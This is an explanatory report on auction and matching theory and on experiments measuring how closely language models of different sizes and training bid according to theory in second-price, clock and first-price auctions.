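# How reasoning training and scale change the way language models play in auctions and matching

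## What auction and matching theory predicts, and what makes a model stronger

An auction sells an item to one of several bidders, and a matching procedure assigns people to places, such as pupils to schools or new doctors to hospitals. Economists who design auctions and matching procedures usually predict a rule's effects by assuming that all participants do what is best for themselves, though people often don't. Large language models can now bid, rank options and negotiate for users, and they may come closer to doing so, especially if they are trained to reason at length before answering. If they do, rules that work well in theory would work better in practice, but participants would also find weaknesses in other rules that most people never notice.

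### Mechanisms, dominant strategies and equilibria

Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz, who began the theory of mechanism design, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A message might be a bid or a ranked list of schools. Mechanisms are hard to design because a good outcome depends on facts that only the participants know, and they may gain by misstating them.

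In the Academy's example, Erika owns a piano worth *x* to her and *y* to Peter. They name prices simultaneously, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, they would trade exactly when *y* exceeds *x*. But Erika does better by asking slightly more than *x*. She loses only the sales where Peter's offer is just above *x*, which would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a higher price on all the others. Peter has the same reason to offer less than *y*. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each price is a linear function of value, the best they can do is trade only when *y* exceeds *x* by at least a quarter. A piano worth 0.5 to Erika and 0.7 to Peter therefore stays unsold, although both would gain from a sale at 0.6.

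A designer can sometimes remove the reason to misreport. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey proposed this rule in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* and explained why bidders should bid exactly what the item is worth to them. If a bidder values the item at $45, bidding $38 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $38 and $45, and the bidder then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding $52 makes a difference only when the best rival bid is between $45 and $52, and the bidder then overpays. Bidding $45 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

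A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, write this as an inequality, which in simplified notation reads:

*u*(truth, others' reports) ≥ *u*(any other report, others' reports)

Here *u* is the participant's payoff, judged by their true preferences. The inequality must hold for every participant, every true preference, every possible lie and every combination of reports by the others. If even one participant could gain a cent by lying even once, the mechanism is not strategy-proof and is called manipulable.

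The ascending-clock auction is another way to implement the second-price rule. The price rises from zero in small steps, each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave, and the last one remaining pays the price at which the last rival left. Staying until the price reaches one's value is again a dominant strategy. The auction also has a stronger property, obvious strategy-proofness. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) describes this as meaning that, wherever a bidder might depart from the strategy, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

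In a first-price auction, by contrast, an honest bid earns nothing even when it wins, because the winner pays their own bid. Bids are sealed, and the highest one wins. Bidding below one's value, which auction theorists call shading, makes winning more profitable but less likely, and the right amount of shading depends on how the rivals bid. Theory therefore uses the weaker notion of equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for *N* bidders who care only about expected profit and whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. Each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value, which is two thirds when there are three bidders.

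The equilibrium bid in a first-price auction may not be the best bid if the other bidders don't play the equilibrium. Suppose values run up to $60 and one of three bidders has a value of $45, so her equilibrium bid is $30. If both rivals bid only a third of their values, neither bids more than $20. She can then win for certain by bidding just above $20, which earns her about $25 instead of the $15 she would earn by bidding $30. In a second-price auction, she would have no reason to change her bid even if her rivals bid this low.

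Dominant strategies appeal to designers mainly because a participant's best choice does not depend on what others do. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2011) lists several advantages. The prediction holds even if participants have mistaken beliefs about one another, and nobody has to spend effort finding out what the others want or intend to do. People who lack the information or skill to play strategically are not at a disadvantage. Participants' reports also give policymakers usable data on true preferences. Lubin and Parkes add that officials can give everyone the same honest advice. They argue that a mechanism that is truthful only in equilibrium loses most of these advantages and works only if the designer correctly guessed what participants want.

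### Measuring the distance from theory

Theoretical bids differ from one auction format to another, so a comparison across formats needs a common scale. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, use the scaled mean absolute deviation (SMAD), or scaled deviation for short:

SMAD = 100 × (mean of |bid − theoretical bid|) ÷ (mean theoretical bid)

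Here are three invented bids in a first-price auction with three bidders, where theory recommends two thirds of value.

| Value | Theoretical bid | Actual bid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $10 | $13 | $3 |
| $30 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| $45 | $30 | $24 | $6 |

The mean distance is $3 and the mean theoretical bid is $20, so the scaled deviation is 100 × 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. A bidder who always follows the theory scores zero.

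Scaled deviation doesn't show whether bids are too high or too low. The $13 bid is too high and the $24 bid too low, but both add to the total. It also measures distance in bids, which can be a poor guide to money lost. Someone who values an item at $45 and bids $40 in a second-price auction loses nothing unless the best rival bid falls between $40 and $45. In a first-price auction, the theoretical bid is also based on the assumption that rivals play the equilibrium. The bidder who offered just over $20 against timid rivals was about a third below the theoretical bid but was making the best choice available. A low scaled deviation is therefore good evidence that a model knows and applies the theory, but weaker evidence that its choices are near-rational, meaning that they give up little payoff.

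### When better play means less honesty

Suppose the three bidders in the table had all bid their values. Their scaled deviation would be zero in a second-price auction, where truthful bidding is optimal. In the first-price auction it would be 50%, far worse than for the bids they actually made. A model that moves closer to theory will therefore become more truthful in a strategy-proof mechanism and less truthful in a manipulable one.

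Strategic behaviour is more troubling in school admissions than in first-price auctions, where everyone involved expects shading. Until 2005 Boston's public schools used a manipulable rule that placed as many pupils as possible in their first choices before considering anyone's second choice. A child who missed out on a popular first choice could find the second already filled by children with weaker claims to a place. Families unlikely to get their favourite school therefore often did better to rank a safer one first. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) quotes the district's guide, which told parents wanting a better chance at their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group circulated similar tips. Other families ranked schools sincerely or strategised badly, and many children who received none of their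 listed schools could have had one of them with a different ranking.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, modelled sincere families, who report their true preferences, and sophisticated families, who choose their best reply. In equilibrium, sincere students lose priority to sophisticated ones. This unfairness was a major factor in Boston's decision in July 2005 to switch to a strategy-proof rule.

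If each family had delegated its list to a language model, a more capable model would have misreported more often and more skilfully under the old rule, at the expense of families with weaker models or none. Under the new rule, the same ability to work out which list brings the best school would have led that model to tell the truth. The same change in a model can therefore be described as "more rational" or "more exploitative", depending on the rules.

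Misreporting should still be distinguished from exploitation, which means gaining from a gap in the rules in a way the designer did not intend. Macmillan's *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*, a textbook chapter, argues that voting against one's true preferences is usually no more "inherently evil" than submitting a sealed bid for a lamp well below its worth. Both involve the same calculation, but they differ in whether the people running the procedure were counting on honest answers.

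Designers cannot always choose a strategy-proof rule. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic misrepresentation. Lubin and Parkes list similar impossibility results for matching and for multi-item auctions, and note that manipulable rules are common in practice, including in auctions for search advertisements and United States Treasury debt. These rules differ in how much a manipulator has to know. Azevedo and Budish identify rules that reward misreporting even in a very large market, where no single participant can move prices. Boston's old rule was one of these, since a family could manipulate it with little more than a rough idea of which schools were popular. A person can easily find that information, and a model with web access can presumably find it more easily still.

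Strategy-proofness also guarantees only that no one can gain by lying alone. Vickrey qualified his argument with the words "collusion aside". If three bidders value an item at $45, $40 and $15 and all bid honestly, the winner pays $40. If the $40 bidder agrees to stay out in return for a share of the gain, the price drops to $15. Together the two bidders gain $25 at the seller's expense, though neither could have gained by lying alone.

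### Three ways for a model to be stronger

Whether stronger models play closer to theory depends on what "stronger" means, and the word covers three different things.

One way to make a model stronger is to scale it up, by giving it more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more text to learn from during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Gains from size tend to diminish. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) estimate that with twice the parameters, a model in one family could typically add up lists of numbers only about 1.6 times as long.

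Reinforcement learning on reasoning is a separate kind of training that follows pretraining. The developer gives the pretrained model problems with checkable answers and rewards the attempts that get them right, which makes the reasoning behind those attempts more likely in future. The result is a reasoning model, which writes out extended reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method to its existing base model.

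The remaining sense is thinking time, the number of reasoning tokens (words or fragments of words) a model produces before it commits to an action. Experimenters can vary this without retraining the model. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) forced the same models to write between 0 and 768 tokens before choosing a bid. Training is a one-time expense, but thinking time costs money at every decision, so a bidder might pay for more thinking in an auction that matters.

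In practice the three usually occur together. During the reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's thinking time rose steadily without anyone instructing it to write more, so a model with this training usually also thinks for longer. The effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning are also hard to separate. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess from scratch, because the text used to train ordinary language models is too vast and uncontrolled to show which stage produced a given behaviour. They found that a model's error at the end of pretraining predicted how well it would perform after a given amount of reinforcement learning. An improvement that appears only after reinforcement learning may therefore depend a good deal on pretraining.

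Models on the market also differ in maker and release date, which makes the effects of reasoning training and scale harder to isolate. Shah and colleagues ran five models through the same auctions. Three are large models without extended reasoning: OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025). The other two are OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (August 2025), a reasoning model, and Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini bids closer to theory than GPT-4o, but because the only reasoning model is also the newest, the cause could be reinforcement learning, the tokens it spends on each bid, or a year of other changes at OpenAI, perhaps including more auction theory in the training text. Llama-3-8B is both the only small model and the only one from Meta, so the effect of its size can't be separated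 from that of its maker.

Comparisons are cleaner when researchers hold more factors constant, for example by testing several sizes from one model family or by giving one model different amounts of thinking time. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, they need versions of the same model from before and after that training, and for most commercial models only the developer has both.

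## Bidding one's value in second-price auctions

Second-price auctions are a good first test of whether stronger models play closer to theory. Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in these auctions, so researchers can measure how far each bid is from the bidder's value.

### Why no other bid does better

The earlier example of a bidder with a value of $45 extends to a general proof. Call the bidder's value *v*, her bid *b* and the highest rival bid *m*. She pays *m* and earns *v* − *m* if she wins, and earns nothing if she loses. Her bid determines which of these two amounts she earns but doesn't change either one. The proof has three cases.

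- If *m* is below *v*, winning is profitable. A bid of *v* wins, and so does any other bid above *m*, with the same profit. A bid below *m* loses and earns zero.
- If *m* is above *v*, winning would cost her money. A bid of *v* loses and earns zero. A bid above *m* wins at a loss.
- If *m* equals *v*, winning and losing are both worth zero, so it doesn't matter who gets the item.

Bidding *v* always earns the larger of *v* − *m* and zero. No bid can earn more, because these are the only two possible profits. The table shows the profit of a bidder whose value is $30.

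| Highest rival bid | Bids $20 | Bids $30 | Bids $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| $25 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $35 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| $45 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A slightly wrong bid costs little in expected profit, because it changes the result only when the highest rival bid is close to the bidder's value, and winning then brings little gain or loss. Suppose a bidder with value *v* faces two rivals who bid their values, and all values are drawn independently and uniformly between zero and *M*. The chance that both rivals bid below *m* is (*m*/*M*)², so bidding *v* earns an expected profit of *v*³/3*M*². Bidding a fraction *c* of *v* earns 3*c*² − 2*c*³ of that profit. A bidder who always misses her value by a tenth is therefore still near-rational, since bidding 90% of value keeps about 97% of the profit. Bidding two thirds of value keeps about 74%, and bidding half keeps 50%.

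### Sealed bids from five models

Shah and colleagues ran this auction with the five models introduced earlier. Three copies of the same model bid against one another, each with a value drawn independently and uniformly from $0 to $49. Each copy received the rules, its own value and an instruction to maximise expected profit, then wrote a plan of up to 100 words and submitted a bid. Each auction used new values, and the copies received no feedback from earlier auctions.

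They also estimated how people would score. Published experiments rarely include individual bids, so they fitted a simple bidding model to summary statistics from a 1993 laboratory study by John Kagel and Dan Levin, then simulated bids from the model. The simulated bids had a scaled deviation of 5.6%, with a plausible range of 4.5% to 6.8%.

| Bidder | Scaled deviation | Bids within 2% of value | Share of misses that were too low |
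|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 4% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 31% | 81% |
| People (reconstructed) | 5.6% | 27% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 99% | one miss only |

The average value is $24.50, so GPT-5-mini's score amounts to about five cents a bid and Llama-3-8B's to more than $13. The human row is only a rough guide because Kagel and Levin studied larger groups and used their own definition of bidding at value to calculate the 27%.

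The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the three in the middle is less certain. In another batch of auctions with the same standard rules, GPT-4o scored 11.8%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 8.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.0%, so the first two changed places. GPT-4o's score also rose as high as 14.8% when Shah and colleagues changed its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. GPT-4o didn't improve with experience either. Over 15 rounds in which it could see earlier results, its error was 12.8% in the first five rounds and 14.5% in the last five, a difference that chance could easily explain.

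When they don't bid their value, people tend to overbid, while models tend to underbid. In Kagel and Levin's experiment, 67% of bids were above value and 6% were below. Most of the wrong bids from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama were too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid more often than it underbid, but it mostly underbid when Shah and colleagues repeated the auction with values correlated across bidders.

Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, explains why people are tempted to bid above their value. A higher bid makes winning more likely and never raises the price of an item the bidder would have won anyway. A bidder has to think case by case to notice that the extra wins all come at prices above her value.

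The models seem to make a different mistake, which is to bid as if winners paid their own bids. Zhu and colleagues analysed about 14,000 short plans that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B wrote before bidding in second-price auctions. The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. With a value of $34, GPT-4o wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. It planned to bid below value in 68% of its second-price plans and 66% of its first-price plans, so the payment rule made almost no difference.

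Such plans predict a model's bid well, though Zhu and colleagues point out that they may not reveal how the model reached it. When a plan named an amount, the bid differed from it by less than a dollar on average in all four models, so most of the error in the bids was already in the plan.

### Near misses and exact truth

The share of exactly truthful bids can greatly understate how well a model bids. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Meta models, neither of them a reasoning model. Each auction had three bidders, and the highest value among them was $90. In the role of the bidder with that value, Llama 4 Scout, the larger model, bid exactly $90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one (3.3%).

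The smaller model's bids ranged from $75 to $100 and averaged $0.93 below value, with a standard deviation of $5.43, so it missed its value by at most about 6% on average. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions. Since the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, the winner's misses didn't change what it paid.

Albayaydh and Zhao take the contrast as evidence that a mechanism's incentive guarantee does not automatically carry over to the models that use it. The contrast supports this for exact truthfulness, but both models met the standard of near-rationality. Scout's perfect score suggests that a model can bid its value without reasoning training, at least in a very simple case. The figures cover only the winning bidder, always with the same value, and a model that bids well with a value of $90 may bid badly with a value of $12.

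In the experiment's first run, a measurement error looked like a strategic one. Scout seemed less truthful because the program that read its answers took the first number it found instead of the last, and so mistook the step numbers in Scout's reasoning for bids. Albayaydh and Zhao fixed the program and ran the auctions again.

### Why the ascending clock is easier

The ascending clock should produce the same winner and the same price as sealed bids, but people play it far better. Li describes a 1987 experiment in which Kagel and colleagues had subjects play one format or the other 30 times. The final price equalled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76% of clock auctions but in no more than 20% of sealed-bid auctions, where prices were still far from the prediction after 30 rounds.

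Li's explanation is obvious strategy-proofness. The proof above compares two bids separately for each possible *m*, and a bidder who loses track of the cases can go wrong. With the clock, she doesn't have to consider each case. Suppose her value is $30 and the price has reached $20. Leaving now gets her nothing, which is also the worst that can happen if she stays and plans to leave at $30, so staying is safe whatever her rivals do. Once the price passes $30, leaving still gets her nothing, but staying can only win her the item at a loss.

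The two standards differ in what they ask her to compare:

- Dominance: for every *m*, *u*(truth, *m*) ≥ *u*(deviation, *m*).
- Obvious dominance: the lowest possible *u*(truth, *m*) ≥ the highest possible *u*(deviation, *m*′).

Here *m* and *m*′ can be any rival behaviour that is still possible when the two strategies first differ, and they need not be the same. Truthful bidding in a sealed second-price auction fails the second test, because a truthful bid of $30 can earn nothing if a rival bids more, while a bid of $40 can earn almost $30 if the rivals bid close to nothing. Bidding $40 never does better than bidding $30 against the same rival bids, but a bidder can't see this by comparing the worst case of bidding $30 with the best case of bidding $40.

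Li proved that a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof exactly when participants can recognise truth-telling as dominant from a partial description that leaves out how the result depends on moves they don't observe. The United States used this property in a large spectrum auction completed in 2017. In one part of the auction, the Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights, making each station a series of falling offers. Most stations couldn't check the complicated algorithms behind the offers, but they could see that they should accept until the offer fell below what staying on air was worth to them, and then quit.

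Obvious strategy-proofness may not be the main reason why the clock helps. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, argues that comparing neighbouring bids also makes the problem easier. In Zhang's example, a bidder values an item at $3.50, bids must be whole dollars, and nobody wins if there is a tie for the highest bid. The best bid is $4. She has to consider three cases to see that it beats $7 (a highest rival bid of $4, $5 or $6), but only one to see that it beats the neighbouring bid of $3 (a highest rival bid of $3). Wherever she starts, moving a dollar at a time to a better bid brings her to $4. She makes the same kind of comparison in a clock auction, because at each price she chooses between leaving now and leaving one step later.

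Zhang supports this with a 2022 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This format is not obviously strategy-proof, since bidders make no decisions after submitting a bid. It still removed about half of the difference in errors between sealed bids and a clock on which bidders see their rivals leave. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40% of the difference. Making the decisions step by step, which is what makes the clock obviously strategy-proof, accounted for only 12%, which was not statistically significant. Zhang acknowledges that merely watching the clock could also have reduced errors because people learned from what they saw.

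### What the clock does for weaker models

Shah and colleagues tested the clock auction with correlated values. Each bidder's value was the sum of a part between $0 and $29, shared by all three bidders, and a private part between $0 and $20. Bidders still knew their own values exactly, so bidding truthfully was still a dominant strategy, but the clock results should be compared with sealed-bid results for the same kind of values.

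| Bidder | Sealed bid | Clock, rivals' exits shown | Clock, rivals' exits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | 5.7% | too few bids |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | too few bids | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | too few bids | too few bids |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.4% | no bids | no bids |
| People (reconstructed) | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The clock format helped every model with enough data, and it helped GPT-4o more than it helps people. The comparison is imperfect because a clock auction shows only when the losers leave, while the sealed-bid figures include the winners too. This difference can hardly explain a drop as large as GPT-4o's. The figures for Claude and Gemini are based on 46 bids each.

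GPT-5-mini's results are missing because it stated the dominant strategy but did not complete the step-by-step procedure in any run. The software required each bidder to decide at every price whether to stay, so Shah and colleagues had no exit prices to record. A bidder who announces that she will leave at her value gives the auctioneer the same information as a sealed bid, but this software had no way to accept it. The missing results are therefore not evidence that GPT-5-mini misunderstood the auction. They do show that a model can state the right strategy and still fail to carry it out in the form the auctioneer requires, which would matter in a real clock auction.

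Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with independent values and hidden exits. The average sealed bid was $3.30 below value for GPT-4o and $5.30 below for Gemma. With the clock, the gaps shrank to $0.50 and $0.30. Claude's gap fell from $0.50 to $0.10 and Gemini's from $1.60 to $1.20. Bids above and below value partly cancel in these averages, but the very large errors also largely disappeared. Unlike the people who could watch others leave, the models received no information about their rivals during the auction, so they could not learn from them.

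Stating the rule also made little difference to how well a model followed it. Claude left clock auctions at prices an average of $0.27 from its value when its plan included the rule of staying in while the price was below its value, and $0.43 when it didn't. Both gaps are smaller than the clock's $0.50 step.

Some models get part of the benefit without a clock. Shah and colleagues kept the sealed bid but told models to think of it as an automatic exit price on an imaginary clock. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, Gemma's from 26.3% to 13.5% and Claude's only from 8.1% to 7.1%. The setup resembles the experiment in which people watched a clock carry out their sealed bids, and the results for GPT-4o and Gemma fit Zhang's account. Gemini's error rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues note that Gemini was already closest to truthful bidding and so had the least to gain, which could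 explain a lack of improvement but not a near doubling of its error.

If sealed bids are hard because they require case-by-case thinking, spelling out the cases should also help. Zhu and colleagues included this in a test of twenty changes to the prompt. The main results follow.

| Change to the prompt | Mean error before | Mean error after |
|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens if the bidder wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
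| States that the bid decides whether one wins, not what one pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the rivals are likely to do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two changes gave the models the key fact about the payment rule, and both helped. The worst-case prompt included a request for more reasoning but not that fact, and it had no detectable effect on bids. Asking about rivals made the bidding worse, presumably because it suggested that their behaviour should affect the bid. The evidence for the two improvements is decent but not overwhelming. Both were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but narrowly missed the usual threshold after Zhu and colleagues corrected for trying twenty changes.

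The models' written plans did not reflect the improvement. After the models read that the bid decides only whether one wins, none of their 600 plans repeated the point. In the worst-case condition, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. A designer who judged these prompts by the models' explanations would have chosen the less effective one.

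### Newer models and the menu failure

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeat the experiment with four more capable models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the standard description, these models' bids differed from their values by an average of $0.03. That left almost no error to correct, and the prompt additions that had helped the weaker models made no difference.

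The newer models' plans also differed in that many formally argued that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, much like a worked answer to a mathematics problem. For each of the weaker models, such derivations were the main content of at most 1.2% of plans.

| Model | Plans with a formal derivation | Mean error, standard wording | Mean error, menu wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
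| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | $0.00 | $8.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | $0.12 | $2.24 |

The last column shows results for the same auction, described differently. The standard text says that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The menu version says that each bidder faces a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else, and that a bidder who bids more than this wins and pays that price. Economists devised such descriptions to make strategy-proofness easier to see, since they show that bidders cannot influence the price they face. An earlier study found no reliable effect on how people bid.

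Claude Sonnet 5 bid exactly its value under the standard wording, but under the menu wording it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead. With three bidders, that equilibrium is to bid two thirds of one's value, and Sonnet 5 bid accordingly. Zhu and colleagues found 145 plans with this mistake, most of them under the menu wording, with bids averaging $8.81 below value. Sonnet 5's mean error under the menu wording was $8.70. A third of the average value is only a little over $8, which suggests that it made this mistake on nearly every bid. The weaker models, which had bid less accurately under the standard wording, had a mean error of only $3.55 under the menu wording.

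By the earlier formula, this error costs a bidder who offers two thirds of her value about a quarter of her expected profit when her rivals bid their full values. If all three bidders make the same mistake, the item still goes to the one who values it most, but the seller receives a third less.

One possible explanation is that the menu text never uses the phrase "second-highest bid". Sonnet 5 may have relied on that phrase to recognise a famous textbook problem and, without it, mistaken the auction for the more familiar first-price kind. If so, its perfect score under the standard wording came partly from recall and not only from reasoning about the rules. The two GPT-5 models either reasoned from the stated rules or recognised the auction in its new wording, and their zero error is consistent with both. Wording also affected Sonnet 5 in the clock auction. It dropped out an average of $0.49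 from its value, about one step of the clock, when given a plain description, and $2.12 away when given the description from the correlated-values version.

Zhu and colleagues say that their data do not identify the models' training history or the cause of the newer models' accuracy, although the formal derivations suggest a possible role for reasoning training. The four newer models also differ from most of the weaker ones in age and in several other ways. Formal derivation does not guarantee a good bid, since Sonnet 5 failed by relying on derivations that were correct for another auction.

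Zhu and colleagues' paper dates from the end of September 2026, and none of these experiments covers a model released after that. Later models have little room to improve on an average error of three cents under the standard wording. The experiments don't show whether later models would also bid their value when the rules are described in unfamiliar words, a harder test that Sonnet 5 failed.

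## Bidding in first-price and common-value auctions

In a first-price auction, the best bid depends on how many rivals there are, what the item is worth to them and how they bid, so there is no fixed rule like bidding one's value. In a common-value auction, the bidder also doesn't know what the item is worth to her.

### How much to shade a bid

Take *n* bidders whose values fall independently and uniformly between 0 and *M*, and suppose each rival bids a fixed fraction *a* of their value. A bid of *b* beats a given rival if that rival's value is below *b*/*a*, which has a probability of *b*/*aM*. To win, the bid has to beat all *n* − 1 rivals. A bidder with value *v* therefore has an expected profit of

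(*v* − *b*) × (*b*/*aM*)ⁿ⁻¹

Expected profit is highest where its derivative with respect to *b* is zero, which happens when (*n* − 1)(*v* − *b*) = *b*. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = *v* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

If everyone bids this fraction of their value, nobody gains by changing, so this is the equilibrium that Vickrey found. The best bid doesn't depend on the rivals' fraction *a*, so it is the same against rivals who all bid 85% of their values, or 95%. It stops being best only when it exceeds the highest bid the rivals could make, as it did with the timid rivals described earlier, who never bid more than $20.

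*Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a paper on blockchain auctions, also derives the equilibrium for other distributions of values. Each bidder assumes her value is the highest and bids the average highest rival value under that assumption. If her value is $30 and two rivals' values are spread evenly between $0 and $30, the higher of the two averages $20, so she bids $20. With nine rivals she would bid $27, so bidders shade less as competition increases.

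The table shows a bidder with a value of $30 facing two rivals who play the equilibrium, when values run from 0 to $49.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if she wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15.00 | 21% | $15.00 | $3.16 |
| $20.00 | 37% | $10.00 | $3.75 |
| $24.60 | 57% | $5.40 | $3.06 |
| $27.00 | 68% | $3.00 | $2.05 |
| $30.00 | 84% | $0.00 | $0.00 |

If she bids $24.60, which is 82% of her value, her expected profit is 18% lower than if she bids $20. The formula 3*c*² − 2*c*³ from the second-price auction also holds here, with *c* now the bid divided by the best bid, so a bid 10% above or below the best one again reduces expected profit by about 3%.

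The loss is larger when everyone overbids. If all three bid 82% of their values, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but the expected profit of a bidder with a value of $30 falls from $3.75 to $2.02. The seller collects 23% more.

### First-price results from the five models

Shah and colleagues ran first-price auctions with the same five models, three bidders and range of values as in their second-price test.

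| Bidder | Scaled deviation | Bids within 2% of theory | Share of misses that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 3% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 1% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.08% | 100% | no misses |

The average theoretical bid is about $16.33, so the three large models without reasoning training missed by roughly $4 to $4.50 per bid, and GPT-5-mini missed by little more than a cent. GPT-4o's figure comes from 285 bids and the others from 87 to 90 each, which is enough data to show a difference this large. GPT-4o didn't improve with practice here either. Its error was 25.2% in both the first five and the last five of 15 rounds.

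A risk-averse bidder may reasonably bid above the equilibrium, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning, and economists have often explained people's high bids this way. But the models had instructions to maximise expected profit, and the bid that does so is two thirds of value. This holds even though their rivals were overbidding copies of themselves, at least if those copies bid a roughly constant fraction of value.

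Shah and colleagues report a human score of 24.8% from auctions with five bidders, which is close to Claude's score. This figure is hard to trust because their explanation, that people bid almost their full value, conflicts with their table of fitted parameters, where three quarters of human bids are at the equilibrium.

### One habit under three payment rules

The weaker models' high bids look less like failed calculations when compared with the same models' bids under other payment rules. Zhu and colleagues compared average bids in first-, second- and third-price auctions. In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. This price is usually low enough that bidders gain by bidding above their value, and with three bidders the equilibrium is to bid twice one's value.

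| Average bid as a share of value | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 67% | 100% | 200% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98% | 107% | 107% |

In theory, the bid should triple from the first column to the last. GPT-4o's bid rose by only six percentage points, and Gemma's fell. Under the third-price rule, 60% of GPT-4o's plans included bidding below value, not much less often than under the other two rules. GPT-4o's results are the most reliable because they come from at least 3,600 plans per rule, compared with 150 to 330 for the other models.

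A habit like this could also explain why the three large models without reasoning training have higher scaled deviations in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do. Shah and colleagues conclude that first-price auctions are harder for these models. But a bidder who ignores the payment rule and always offers 85% of value has a scaled deviation of 15% in the second-price auction and 27.5% in the first-price one. The deviations differ because 85% of value is closer to the theoretical bid in the second-price auction, not because either auction is harder for this bidder.

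The order reverses for anyone who habitually bids less than 80% of value, with larger deviations in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. Llama-3-8B, which mostly bids too low, deviates by 38.2% in first-price auctions and 54.9% in second-price ones. A designer who used such models to find out which auction is easier to play could mistake the effect of a fixed bidding habit for a difference in difficulty.

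GPT-5-mini changed its bids with the rule, from two thirds of value in one auction to full value in the other, so its low scores can't come from bidding the same way in both. They could still come from memory, since the uniform first-price auction is a standard textbook exercise whose answer is to bid (*n* − 1)/*n* of value. Real bidders seldom face such a simple problem. Khaleti and colleagues, who report that first-price rules have spread in display advertising, gave their models estimated chances of winning at different bids instead of a uniform distribution.

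### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of its value, called a signal. Offshore oil drilling rights are the usual example. Even if the signals are correct on average, the highest one is usually too high, and whoever holds it is the most likely to win. A bidder who doesn't allow for this pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

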